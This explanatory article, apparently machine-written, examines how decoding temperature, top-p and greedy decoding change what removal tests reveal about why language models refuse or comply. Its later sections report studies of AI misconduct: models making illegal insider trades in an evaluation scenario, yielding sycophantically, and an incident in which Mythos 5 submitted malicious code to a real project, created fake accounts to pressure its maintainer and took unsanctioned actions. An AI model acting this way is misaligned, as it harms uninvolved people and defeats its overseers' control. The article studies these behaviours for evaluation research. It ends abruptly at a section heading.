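# Decoding temperature, greedy decoding and the stability of reason attributions to language models

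## What are temperature, greedy decoding and a reason attribution?

A large language model takes a piece of text and computes how probable each word or word fragment is to come next. A separate rule, the decoding setting, turns those probabilities into the text a user reads. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option. Sampling draws an option at random according to the probabilities, and a number called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable options. To find out why a model gave a particular answer, researchers and users usually change the prompt and see how the output changes. The output also depends on the decoding setting, so what they find can depend on that setting too.

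Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make fireworks at home and adds that a ten-year-old will be helping. The model refuses. It may have refused because of the child, or it may refuse everyone who asks about homemade fireworks. A reason attribution is a claim that a model produced an output because of a given consideration, such as "it refused because the prompt mentioned a child". A consideration is any piece of information or argument, in the prompt or in the model's own written reasoning, that someone can add or remove.

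### From probabilities to text

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary that usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A formula converts the logits into probabilities, the decoder picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that the model's part of this process involves no chance. The same weights, text and numerical conditions give the same logits, and chance enters when the decoder draws a token.

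The conversion formula is the softmax with temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the logit of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*), so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between the logits of two competing tokens is their logit gap. A temperature below 1 widens every gap and sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 does the opposite.

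In the fireworks case, imagine that only three tokens could open the reply, with invented logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities, rounded to three decimals, are:

| Token | Logit | T = 0 (greedy) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 2 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| "Sure" | 1 | 0 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| "Well" | 0 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

The first probability column needs a convention because the formula would divide by zero at T = 0. Software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually switches to greedy decoding. As T approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the token with the highest logit, so greedy decoding matches the formula's limit unless tokens tie for first place. In a tie, the limit splits the probability evenly among the tied tokens, whereas a greedy decoder picks one by a fixed rule, typically taking the one that comes first in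 the vocabulary.

"Sorry" is the most likely token at every temperature, but temperature changes how often the decoder picks another. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a work on tutoring software, says that temperature does not change what the model has learned, only how the decoder explores the probabilities. That is right for a single step, but the effect compounds over a whole reply because each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next logits. A reply that opens with "Sure" is likely to continue quite differently from one that opens with "Sorry". Hydari and Iqbal add that in software that acts on a model's output, one token can lead to a different search query or edit to a program.

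Short accounts of language models often describe only greedy decoding. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write that a model generates text by repeatedly appending the most probable next tokens, which is one decoding rule among several. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but the resulting text need not be the most probable text overall. Sampling usually produces a different text. If the leading token had a probability of 0.9 at every step, a sampled reply would match the greedy one for the first fifty tokens about once in 200 runs.

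Aboulalaâ pictures sampling as a dart thrown at random at a line of length 1, which the decoder has cut into pieces as long as each token's probability. Greedy decoding throws no dart and takes the longest piece. Temperature resizes the pieces before the throw. Two further parameters discard some of them:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, drops the rest, and rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1.
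- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, then rescales in the same way.

The number of tokens that top-p keeps depends on the shape of the distribution, and decoders conventionally apply temperature first, so it also depends on the temperature. With p = 0.85, the example keeps three tokens at T = 2, two at T = 1 and only "Sorry" at T = 0.5. At T = 0.5 the decoder is nominally sampling, but at this step it can produce only the greedy choice. Temperature alone does not determine how random a model's output is, so a full description of the decoding settings also includes top-p and top-k.

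### Three kinds of reason

The "because" in a reason attribution can stand for several relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative reason favours or justifies an act. A motivating reason is the consideration the agent acted on, whether or not it was a good one. An explanatory reason helps explain the act, but it need not justify the act or have motivated the agent.

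A shop assistant refuses to sell fireworks to a fifteen-year-old boy. His age is a normative reason for the refusal. If she refuses because of his age, it is also her motivating reason. But she may refuse because the shop closes in two minutes and she wants to go home. His age then still counts in favour of refusing, but it plays no part in her decision. Perhaps she also slept badly and has been short with customers all day. Her bad night helps explain the refusal, even though she never took it to count in favour of refusing.

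People can act for more than one reason at a time. The encyclopedia's example is someone who hoovers early in the morning both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Without the neighbour, they might still hoover then. Any test that looks for reasons by removing them can therefore miss a reason that played a part, because the outcome may not depend on it.

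For a language model, "reason" here means any consideration that passes the removal test described below, which makes it closest to an explanatory reason. Philosophers dispute whether models have motivating reasons in the full sense, which *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) ties to something probably no weaker than belief. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that reasons guide model outputs, while *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current models arguably already respond to reasons to some degree.

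### The removal test

To test a reason attribution, a researcher removes or alters the consideration, holds the rest of the prompt fixed, and checks whether the output changes. American courts use a similar test for discrimination at work. The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* quotes the US Supreme Court's explanation in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that a but-for test directs a court to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

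To follow the instruction, the tester has to decide what, if anything, replaces the removed detail. In the fireworks prompt, the tester could delete the sentence about the ten-year-old or write that a thirty-year-old brother will be helping. The first edit compares mentioning a child with mentioning no companion, while the second compares a child with an adult. A model might respond to one edit but not the other.

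Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, ran a test similar to the first edit. They wrote 500 questions of the kind a child might ask, first with no sign of who was asking and then with wording that implied a child. In a third condition, they kept the neutral wording and added a separate instruction telling the model that it was responding to a child aged 7–11. Another model graded the replies of thirteen models from 1 to 5 for suitability for a child. Scores rose by an average of 0.887 points when the wording implied a child and 1.667 when the instruction gave the age. The higher scores do not necessarily mean that the models refused more often, because the grading treated a refusal that offered no guidance as a failing.

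An instruction to protect children is a different possible reason for a refusal than the mention of a child. *MinorBench* (2025) tested how models handle risky content for children. Most models refused fewer than 10% of requests without explicit child-safety instructions, and adding those instructions sharply raised refusals in nearly all models. That result would not support the claim that a model refused because the user mentioned a ten-year-old.

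*Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) tested prompts that asked for film or television recommendations and included a note that the user was a teenager. The researchers kept the note but replaced one harmless word in the prompt, such as "popular", with "explicit" or "naughty". In five of six models the share of unsuitable replies fell, by as much as 57.3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-27B, largely because the models refused more often. In the sixth, Gemini-3-Flash, the share rose by a similar amount. Whether a model refuses a teenager can therefore depend on a word that has nothing to do with the user's age. However, changing the word also changes what the user is asking for, and Misra and colleagues concede that the models may have been reacting partly to the greater severity of the new request.

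### Two readings of the test

Under greedy decoding, a prompt always produces the same output if the model and computing conditions stay the same. In commercial services they may not, because the way a server groups requests can shift the probabilities slightly. To run the removal test under greedy decoding, the tester deletes the mention of the ten-year-old, runs the prompt again, and checks whether the model still refuses.

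Under sampling, a prompt has many possible outputs, so two runs of the same prompt can disagree. If we use the table's probabilities at T = 1 and count a reply as a refusal if it opens with "Sorry", two runs of the unaltered prompt would disagree about refusing 45% of the time. The tester would therefore learn very little from one run with the child and one without. On the second reading, the test is whether the outcome rate changes, where the outcome rate is the share of runs with a given outcome at a fixed prompt and decoding setting. The size of the change is the effect of the consideration at that setting. Under greedy decoding the outcome rate is always 0 or 1, so it can only stay the same or change by 100 percentage points.

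Published refusal rates often combine results from many prompts and models. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports that refusals rose from 49% to 65% when the researchers rewrote requests to state openly which facts the user wanted to conceal. Those figures cover many prompts and eight models, so they show that the change matters across the collection, but not how often any one model would refuse any one prompt over repeated runs.

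The two readings can rank the same considerations in opposite orders. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *The Probabilities Also Matter* with two edits to a prompt. One raises the probability of an answer from 49% to 51%, and the other from 1% to 49%. If there are only two possible answers, only the first edit changes the greedy output, although the second moves the probability 24 times as far. At T = 1, the second edit has the larger effect. It shifts the outcome rate by 48 points, which a couple of dozen runs would show. The first shifts it by two points, and a tester would need about 10,000 runs of each version to detect that reliably.

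Siegel and colleagues used the example to criticize an earlier method, the Counterfactual Test of Atanasova and colleagues, which counted only flips in the top answer. They instead measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability across all possible answers. With two possible answers, it equals the change in the outcome rate at T = 1. They used greedy decoding and read the answer probabilities directly, so they needed no repeated runs. This works when the answer is a single label, but a refusal can be worded in many ways, so in practice a tester has to estimate its rate by running the prompt many times. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues for repeated runs with models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because such a model defines a distribution over many possible chains of reasoning, and a single chain is inadequate evidence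 of what influenced the result.

However, the result still depends on the temperature setting, even over repeated runs. Millière and Buckner report the same difficulty in attempts to measure a model's confidence by how consistently it answers, where the user's choice of temperature distorts the estimate.

Many researchers test with greedy decoding because it is easy to repeat. Arif and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used greedy decoding in its main experiments for reproducibility, but noted that reasoning models typically use temperature sampling in deployment. Suppose that deleting the ten-year-old from the fireworks prompt changes the greedy response from a refusal to instructions, but only lowers the refusal rate at T = 1 from 51% to 49%. Did the model refuse because of the child?

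## How can a consideration decide the greedy output yet barely matter under sampling?

This happens when two tokens are almost tied. In the fireworks example, the refusal rate at T = 1 was 51% with the ten-year-old in the prompt and 49% without. Mentioning the child moved "Sorry" from just behind "Sure" to just ahead of it. Greedy decoding takes the leading token, however small the lead, so the output switched from complying to refusing. The sampled refusal rate depends on the probability of "Sorry", which rose by only two percentage points.

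An edit can also have a large effect at T = 1 without changing the greedy output, as in Siegel and colleagues' example, where the edit raised an answer's probability from 1% to 49%.

### One choice between two tokens

Suppose that only "Sorry" and "Sure" can open the reply, and that the opening settles whether the model refuses. Let d be the logit gap, here the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". With two tokens, the softmax formula reduces to:

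$$p(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-d/T)}$$

The formula gives a refusal rate that rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as d increases. The curve is steepest at d = 0, where the rate is 50% at every temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the curve steeper, and as the temperature approaches zero it becomes a step at d = 0. This step describes greedy decoding, which never refuses when d is negative and always refuses when d is positive.

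In example A, the fireworks prompt with slightly larger numbers, mentioning the child raises the gap from -0.1 to +0.1. In example B, the user asks how to light sparklers, which the model rarely refuses to explain, and mentioning the child raises the gap from -3 to -0.2. The table gives the refusal rate without and with the child, and the change in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Decoding setting | A: fireworks | Change | B: sparklers | Change |
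|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% → 100% | +100 | 0% → 0% | 0 |
| T = 0.1 | 26.9% → 73.1% | +46.2 | 0.0% → 11.9% | +11.9 |
| T = 1 | 47.5% → 52.5% | +5.0 | 4.7% → 45.0% | +40.3 |
| T = 2 | 48.8% → 51.2% | +2.5 | 18.2% → 47.5% | +29.3 |

A tester who used greedy decoding would conclude that the child determines the answer for fireworks and makes no difference for sparklers. At T = 1, however, the child has eight times as much effect on the sparklers prompt as on the fireworks prompt. The two effects are equal at a temperature of about 0.19.

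In example A the child shifts the gap by only 0.2. The curve's steepest slope is 1/(4T), so at T = 1 a shift of 0.2 can change the refusal rate by at most 5 percentage points. To detect a change that small, a tester would need about 1,600 runs of each version of the prompt, assuming fresh random draws for every run. When the gap is this narrow, small numerical differences between runs on a server can also flip the greedy output, even if nobody edits the prompt.

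In example B the shift is 14 times as large but stops just short of zero. It has no effect under greedy decoding. As the temperature rises, its effect peaks at about 42 points near T = 0.75 and then declines. At high temperatures, the effect of any shift in a two-token choice is close to the size of the shift divided by 4T, so only the size matters. At very low temperatures, the effect depends mainly on whether the shift crosses zero.

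Top-p can produce the greedy pattern without any change in temperature. With only two tokens, one always has at least half the probability, so a decoder with p = 0.5 keeps only the more likely one. Mentioning the child then changes the fireworks refusal rate by 100 points at T = 1. With p = 0.9, the decoder drops "Sorry" on the original sparklers prompt, because "Sure" has 95.3% of the probability, but keeps both tokens once the user mentions the child. The effect in example B therefore rises from 40 points to 45.

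### What stays the same at every temperature

Examples A and B switch order because they start from different gaps. Temperature cannot reverse the order of two considerations that start from the same gap.

Take the sparklers prompt again, with its gap of -3. Mentioning a ten-year-old raises the gap to -0.2, and suppose that mentioning a four-year-old instead raises it to +0.2. To find either effect, we subtract the original refusal rate from the new one. The original rate is the same for both, and the new rate is higher for the larger gap at every positive temperature. The four-year-old therefore always has the larger effect:

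| Decoding setting | Effect of the ten-year-old | Effect of the four-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 points | 100 points |
| T = 0.1 | 11.9 points | 88.1 points |
| T = 1 | 40.3 points | 50.2 points |
| T = 2 | 29.3 points | 34.3 points |

The ratio between the effects changes with temperature. At T = 1 the two ages matter about equally, while at T = 0.1 the younger age matters seven times as much. Greedy decoding can also hide the order of two considerations by giving them the same effect, as it would if neither brought the gap above zero, but it cannot reverse their order.

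The result applies to signed effects, where a fall in refusals counts as less than a rise. If one consideration encourages refusal and another discourages it, temperature can change which has the larger effect in absolute terms. For example, starting from a gap of 1, a move to 3 raises the refusal rate by 22 points at T = 1, and a move to -0.5 lowers it by 35. At T = 5, the first move raises the rate by about 10 points and the second lowers it by about 7.

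Real replies rarely depend on a single choice between two tokens. A model can refuse in many ways, and it chooses many tokens in a row. Either fact alone is enough to invalidate the result.

### Several wordings of one answer

Suppose a model is asked to explain fireworks. It can agree only by starting with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.30. It can refuse by starting with "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Fireworks" or "Making", each with a probability of 0.175. Greedy decoding picks "Sure", so the model complies. Sampling at T = 1 produces a refusal 70% of the time.

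With n equally likely ways to refuse, the refusal rate becomes:

$$p(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(d/T+\ln n)\right)}$$

Here d is the gap between any one refusing token and "Sure", about -0.54. The number of wordings, n, adds a term ln n that does not depend on temperature. At low temperatures d/T is much larger in magnitude than ln n, so the most likely single wording is usually sampled. As the temperature rises, the number of wordings has more effect. The refusal rate is 2% at T = 0.1, passes 50% at about T = 0.39, and reaches 58% at T = 0.5.

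Split wording can even reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose that without the child, the model opens with "Sorry" 55% of the time and "Sure" 45% of the time. Mentioning the child makes the refusals more varied, with some now starting by explaining the danger, and gives the probabilities in the example above. Mentioning the child therefore turns a refusal into compliance under greedy decoding, but raises the refusal rate from 55% to 70% at T = 1. The effect changes direction at about T = 0.53.

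*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described the same problem in multiple-choice tests. Different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", divide its probability between them, so the most probable wording may not express the most probable idea. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this cannot affect the result if the top answer choice leads the next by more than the total probability of all wordings outside the list of choices. The fireworks example does not meet that condition, because "Sure" leads any one refusing token by only 0.125, while the other three refusing tokens have a combined probability of 0.525.

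The way a model divides text into tokens can alone change the greedy output. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that restricts a model to shorter tokens while leaving the probability of every complete text almost unchanged. The researchers applied it to Llama3.2-3B, a small open model, and gave the original and restricted versions the same arithmetic problem. With only one-byte tokens, which are single characters in English text, the restricted model's greedy output differed from the original's after the first sentence but reached the same answer. Sampling at T = 1 would give both versions almost the same outcome rates, because they assign almost the same probabilities to complete texts.

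### Choices that depend on earlier choices

Suppose the user who asks about fireworks adds that a trained adult will supervise. The reply opens either with safety advice (A) or with a list of materials (B), and then either does or does not go on to give dangerous instructions. Mentioning the supervisor has two effects:

- It raises the probability of opening with safety advice from 0.45 to 0.55.
- It raises the probability of dangerous instructions after safety advice from 0.10 to 0.49.

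After a list of materials, the probability of dangerous instructions is 0.90 with or without the supervisor.

Without the supervisor, greedy decoding opens with the list of materials and continues with dangerous instructions. With the supervisor, it opens with safety advice and stops there, because the probability of opening with the list is 0.49, just under one half. The greedy output alone would suggest that mentioning a supervisor makes the model safe.

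At T = 1, the rate of harmful replies is 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.90, or 54%, without the supervisor and 0.55 × 0.49 + 0.45 × 0.90, or about 67%, with it. The supervisor makes the safer opening more likely, which alone would have reduced the rate by 8 points. But it also raises the rate of harm after that opening from 10% to 49%, which adds more than 21 points and does not show up in the greedy output.

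| Decoding setting | Harmful replies without the supervisor | Harmful replies with the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| T = 0.1 | 88% | 47% |
| T = 0.5 | 60% | 68% |
| T = 1 | 54% | 67% |
| T = 2 | 51% | 62% |

The effect changes direction at a temperature of about 0.32. A tester who checked only greedy decoding and T = 0.1 would find that they agree and might wrongly expect T = 1 to agree too.

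Lowering the temperature can make a model's most probable reply rarer, because temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, without taking account of how the probability divides up later. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call a version of the opposite view a common misconception and prove it wrong. To adapt their example, suppose a model can give only three replies. One starts with A and has a probability of 0.40. The other two start with B and have a probability of 0.30 each. The A reply is the most probable, but B is the more probable first token. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the A reply's share from 40% to 31%, and greedy decoding never produces it. Squaring the probabilities of the complete replies and rescaling them would instead raise its share to 47%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, also constructs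 a case in which the two methods favour different first tokens.

### Single tokens that redirect an answer

The examples so far use invented numbers, but Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such branch points in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They call a token a "forking token" if replacing it with a likely alternative would lead to a very different outcome.

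The researchers started with one reply to each question. At each token position in the reply, they inserted in turn up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, and had the model complete the text 30 times after each. A second model extracted the final answers. The researchers then used a statistical test to look for positions where the mix of final answers changed abruptly.

The test found at least one such change in 63% of replies to a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, 43% of replies to general knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, and 27% of replies to school mathematics problems. It found none in a simple coin-flip task.

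One question asked the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the greedy reply named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, the most common final answer among the sampled completions was Robin Tunney, which was correct. After that, the completions converged on Sara. Greedy decoding had therefore produced an answer that was not the model's most common one.

Some forking tokens looked trivial. In a problem about energy use, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis at one point and $504 if it did not. Both were wrong, although the most common answer at the start of the reply had been the correct 21.

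Low-probability tokens can also matter, because a long reply offers many chances to draw one. Bigelow and colleagues estimated how likely a sampled run was to get through the whole original reply without drawing a token that would sharply change the mix of final answers. They counted a change as sharp only if it was larger than a move from a 50–50 split to 85–15. The average chance ranged from 13% to 33% across the seven tasks. It was 20% for coin flips, even though the original replies to that task had shown no abrupt changes. A greedy reply can therefore look steady even when alternative tokens along the way would sharply change the likely answers.

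This is good evidence that forking tokens exist, but weak evidence of how common they are in current models. The researchers analysed only about 30 questions per task, because each reply required roughly a million output tokens, and the model they used, GPT-3.5, is now old. They also changed the model's output, not its prompt, so they did not test whether a consideration can push a model from one branch to another.

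*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) comes closer to showing how a change in logits can do this. The researchers weakened an internal signal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that favours common tokens, then compared the greedy outputs on three mathematics problems. Each pair of outputs was identical until one token differed. In one problem, the original model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left out the child whose birthday it was. The altered model wrote "invited" and reached the correct answer. The better tokens had already ranked second or third in the original model, so changing their order was enough to change the greedy output. The paper presents these cases as illustrations and does not claim to have isolated the token's causal role.

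### Why long reasoning creates more branch points

When a model writes long reasoning before it answers, each token is another place where the text could branch.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of Qwen3-8B's next-token probabilities at more than a million positions in its reasoning. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. At about half of the positions, the model was almost certain of the next token. At 20% of them, the entropy was above 0.672, which for a choice between two tokens means a split of about 60–40 or more even. The most uncertain tokens included "wait", "however" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

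The researchers then set one temperature for the uncertain positions and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions reduced scores on a mathematics competition much more than lowering it elsewhere. Much of a lower temperature's effect on the final answer therefore comes from the minority of positions that are uncertain.

Not every uncertain position is a real branch point. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that the model may just be choosing between equivalent forms, such as "company" and "company's". To find out, a researcher has to continue the text from each alternative and compare the results. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) skips that check to save computation. It generates one chain and branches from the tokens where the model was least confident, because earlier studies usually found influential tokens there.

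Even when a different token changes the rest of the response, the answer may stay the same. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that replacing the first token of a response leads to distinctly different continuations, but that unlikely first tokens led to correct answers nearly as often as likely ones.

Still, a few branch points can change the answer a long chain reaches. If 20% of positions are uncertain, a chain of 5,000 tokens contains 1,000 of them. Even if 99 in every 100 affect only the wording, ten affect more than that. Under greedy decoding, a consideration that slightly changes the logits throughout the chain can flip the leading token at any near-tie, and all later text follows from the new token. The final answer may therefore change because of a consideration that has almost no effect on the outcome rate under sampling.

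Small effects can also add up under sampling. If a chain contains 101 separate decisions and the final answer follows the majority, a consideration might raise the probability of deciding for refusal from 47.5% to 52.5% each time, the same shift as in example A at T = 1. The refusal rate would then rise by about 38 points, from about 31% to 69%. If the consideration pushed some decisions towards refusal and others away from it, the effects could instead cancel out.

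*Thought Branches* found evidence of this kind of build-up. The researchers gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which this hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they took a chain of reasoning that had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the chain's opening sentences, and sampled 100 completions at T = 0.7.

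The more of the chain the researchers included, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. *Thought Branches* reports that the increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when the prompt included the hint. Because the researchers chose questions on which the hint worked, the results show how an influence can accumulate but not how often it does.

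### Why effects vanish at very high temperatures

As the temperature grows without limit, d/T approaches zero for every gap. In the two-token examples, both refusal rates approach 50% whether or not the user mentions the child. At T = 100, mentioning the child changes the refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points for fireworks and 0.7 for sparklers.

In a real model, every token in the vocabulary approaches the same probability as temperature rises without limit. The output becomes a random string of tokens that neither refuses nor complies, and nothing in the prompt can influence it. In practice, text becomes incoherent at quite moderate temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that above T = 2, more than 90% of the output was noise with top-k, top-p and another common method of discarding unlikely tokens. A fall in refusals at such temperatures may therefore mean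 only that fewer replies make sense.

Under top-k sampling, the k highest-ranked tokens become equally likely as temperature rises towards infinity. Temperature doesn't change the ranking, so these are the same k tokens at every temperature. In this limit, a consideration can affect a single token choice only by changing which tokens are in the top k. For example, if k = 5 and four of the tokens begin a refusal while one begins compliance, the refusal rate is 80%. If removing a consideration replaced two of the refusing tokens with complying ones, the rate would fall to 40%.

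## What have experiments on real models shown?

Many experiments change only the temperature or only the prompt, and very few change both. The published results show that temperature and small details in the prompt can each alter how often a model breaks the law in a test. They rarely show whether a detail that matters at one temperature also matters at another.

### Changing the temperature

In *Low Temperature Evaluations*, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) tested six models for the Aithos Foundation. They used a scenario from a 2024 study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which the model acts as a trading agent for a company close to bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy to discover insider trading. The researchers recorded how often each model made the illegal trade.

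At T = 0, DeepSeek and Qwen did so in about 3–5% of runs. At T = 0.5, the rate was about 50% for DeepSeek and 25% for Qwen, and the rates rose fastest below T = 0.3. Mistral's rate started high and fell as the temperature rose. The Claude and GPT models stayed near zero throughout.

The same effect can explain the opposite trends. Higher temperatures move the rates in a two-token choice towards 50%, so a low violation rate will rise and a high one will fall. DeepSeek's jump to about 50% by T = 0.5 is harder to explain with a single choice. Either the two options were almost tied from the start, or many smaller choices added up.

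The flat results for Claude and GPT are informative only if the models ran at the temperatures the researchers set, and the published summary does not confirm that they did. Some commercial models do not allow users to set the temperature. *SPINE* (2026), a study of how models respond to persistent users, left it unspecified for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra because their extended thinking does not support the parameter.

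The test also relied on one published scenario. Henselmans and Prinzhorn later found that the models that made illegal trades did so more often with the original wording than they did on average across reworded versions. Aithos Foundation's *published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* argues that failures increasingly cluster around the exact prompts evaluators use. The size of the temperature effect may therefore be specific to this wording.

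Earlier work compared greedy decoding with sampling on ordinary benchmarks. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran seven models both ways, sampling 16 to 128 completions per question at T = 1. Greedy decoding usually scored higher, sometimes by a wide margin. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Llama-3-8B scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and averaged 31.8% with sampling. Scores on multiple-choice questions changed much less. The setting could also change which model ranked higher. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B led Llama-3-8B 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding but trailed it 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling.

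Qwen2-7B answered one arithmetic question correctly under greedy decoding but failed in 89% of 128 sampled attempts. Song and colleagues print four of the failed attempts, and each gives a different wrong answer. The correct answer may therefore have been the most common one even though most attempts were wrong. Similarly, one compliant response can be more common than any single refusal even when a model usually refuses.

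Temperature does not always matter. In *SPINE*, a second model played a user who sincerely held a false belief and argued for it for up to 25 turns. DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested on 100 questions at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. At each temperature, DeepSeek eventually asserted the false belief in 91–93% of conversations, with no steady trend across temperatures. This does not contradict the Aithos result, which came from an earlier DeepSeek model making a single decision. A long argument gives a model many opportunities to give in, and a rate already above 90% leaves little room for temperature to raise it.

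### Changing the prompt

Two weeks after the temperature test, Henselmans and Prinzhorn published a follow-up, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*. They kept the temperature at 0.7 and top-p at 0.95, wrote 36 variants of the insider-trading scenario, and ran each one 300 times on seven models. Some variants changed only a name, the punctuation or the formatting, while others rewrote the scenario but preserved the dilemma.

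One set of variants changed only the name of the company that employed the model. Llama-3.3-70B made the illegal trade in 88.3% of runs for Phoenix Asset Management, 77.3% for WhiteStone Inc, 53.0% for Granite Capital and 43.0% for Meridian Partners. With 300 runs per name, the margin of error is at most about six points either way, so chance cannot explain the 45-point spread.

By the removal test, the company's name is a reason for the model's behaviour at T = 0.7. It is at most an explanatory reason, since a firm's name does not count in favour of breaking the law. The result also makes more meaningful edits harder to interpret. If a tester deletes the threat of bankruptcy and the violation rate falls by 30 points, the fall might come from the lost threat or from the change of wording.

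*Framing Matters* (2026) used paraphrased dilemmas as a control to help separate the effect of value-laden framing from that of rewording alone. The researchers sampled several answers to each prompt from three small open models and took the majority answer. Value-laden framing flipped the decision in 36.3–47.2% of cases, while paraphrasing alone flipped it in 18.0–21.5%, roughly half as often.

Another approach is to vary a consideration over several values and look for a pattern. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes tests in which a model could disclose wrongdoing at a company. The researchers kept the content the same and changed the recipient. The model disclosed the wrongdoing in 88% of runs when writing to the board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If public accountability had been the main reason, the reporter and the regulator should have ranked near the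 top. The researchers conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company mattered more.

Tests of sycophancy, the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, also vary what the user says. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) compared an objection such as "I think you are wrong" with the same objection plus a specific alternative answer. They sampled 20 replies per question at T = 0.7. Across five combinations of model and task, naming an answer raised the share of replies giving that answer by 14 to 49 percentage points.

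Gupta and colleagues chose sampling because they expected a greedy test to show a rate of 0% for a model that gives in on 20% of draws. They did not run a greedy test for comparison. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) measured sycophancy only with greedy decoding, to keep the outputs deterministic. If the two studies' results for a model differed, the decoding setting would be one of several possible explanations.

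### Telling a model that its target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether facts about a victim would stop a model from attacking. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had described the maintainer as part of the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

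In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. When a model works on a long task, software periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator then supplied the results of the model's actions for up to 50 turns.

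Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. After about four edits, however, it usually said when asked separately that the attack would harm a real person.

When the researchers kept the 16 edits and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so it had not simply ignored the summary. The attack rate had stayed at 100% with the 16 pieces of evidence about the victim alone, and the added instruction lowered it to 12%. The 12% figure is imprecise with only 25 runs, but the fall is far too large to be chance.

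A measured attack rate can stay at 100% even if edits change the model's probabilities. Suppose the attack depended on one choice and the edits reduced the logit gap in favour of attacking from 10 to 5. At T = 0.7 the attack rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, and at T = 2 it would fall by about 7 points. Järviniemi and colleagues report attack rates by the number of edits but do not compare them across temperatures, so their result does not rule out such an effect.

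The replay's starting point also limits what it shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the original 43 runs. The replay began in one of those nine, after the model had planned the attack. It shows that facts about the victim did not stop an attack in progress, but the same facts in the original instructions might have kept the model from planning one.

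### Resampling the reasoning

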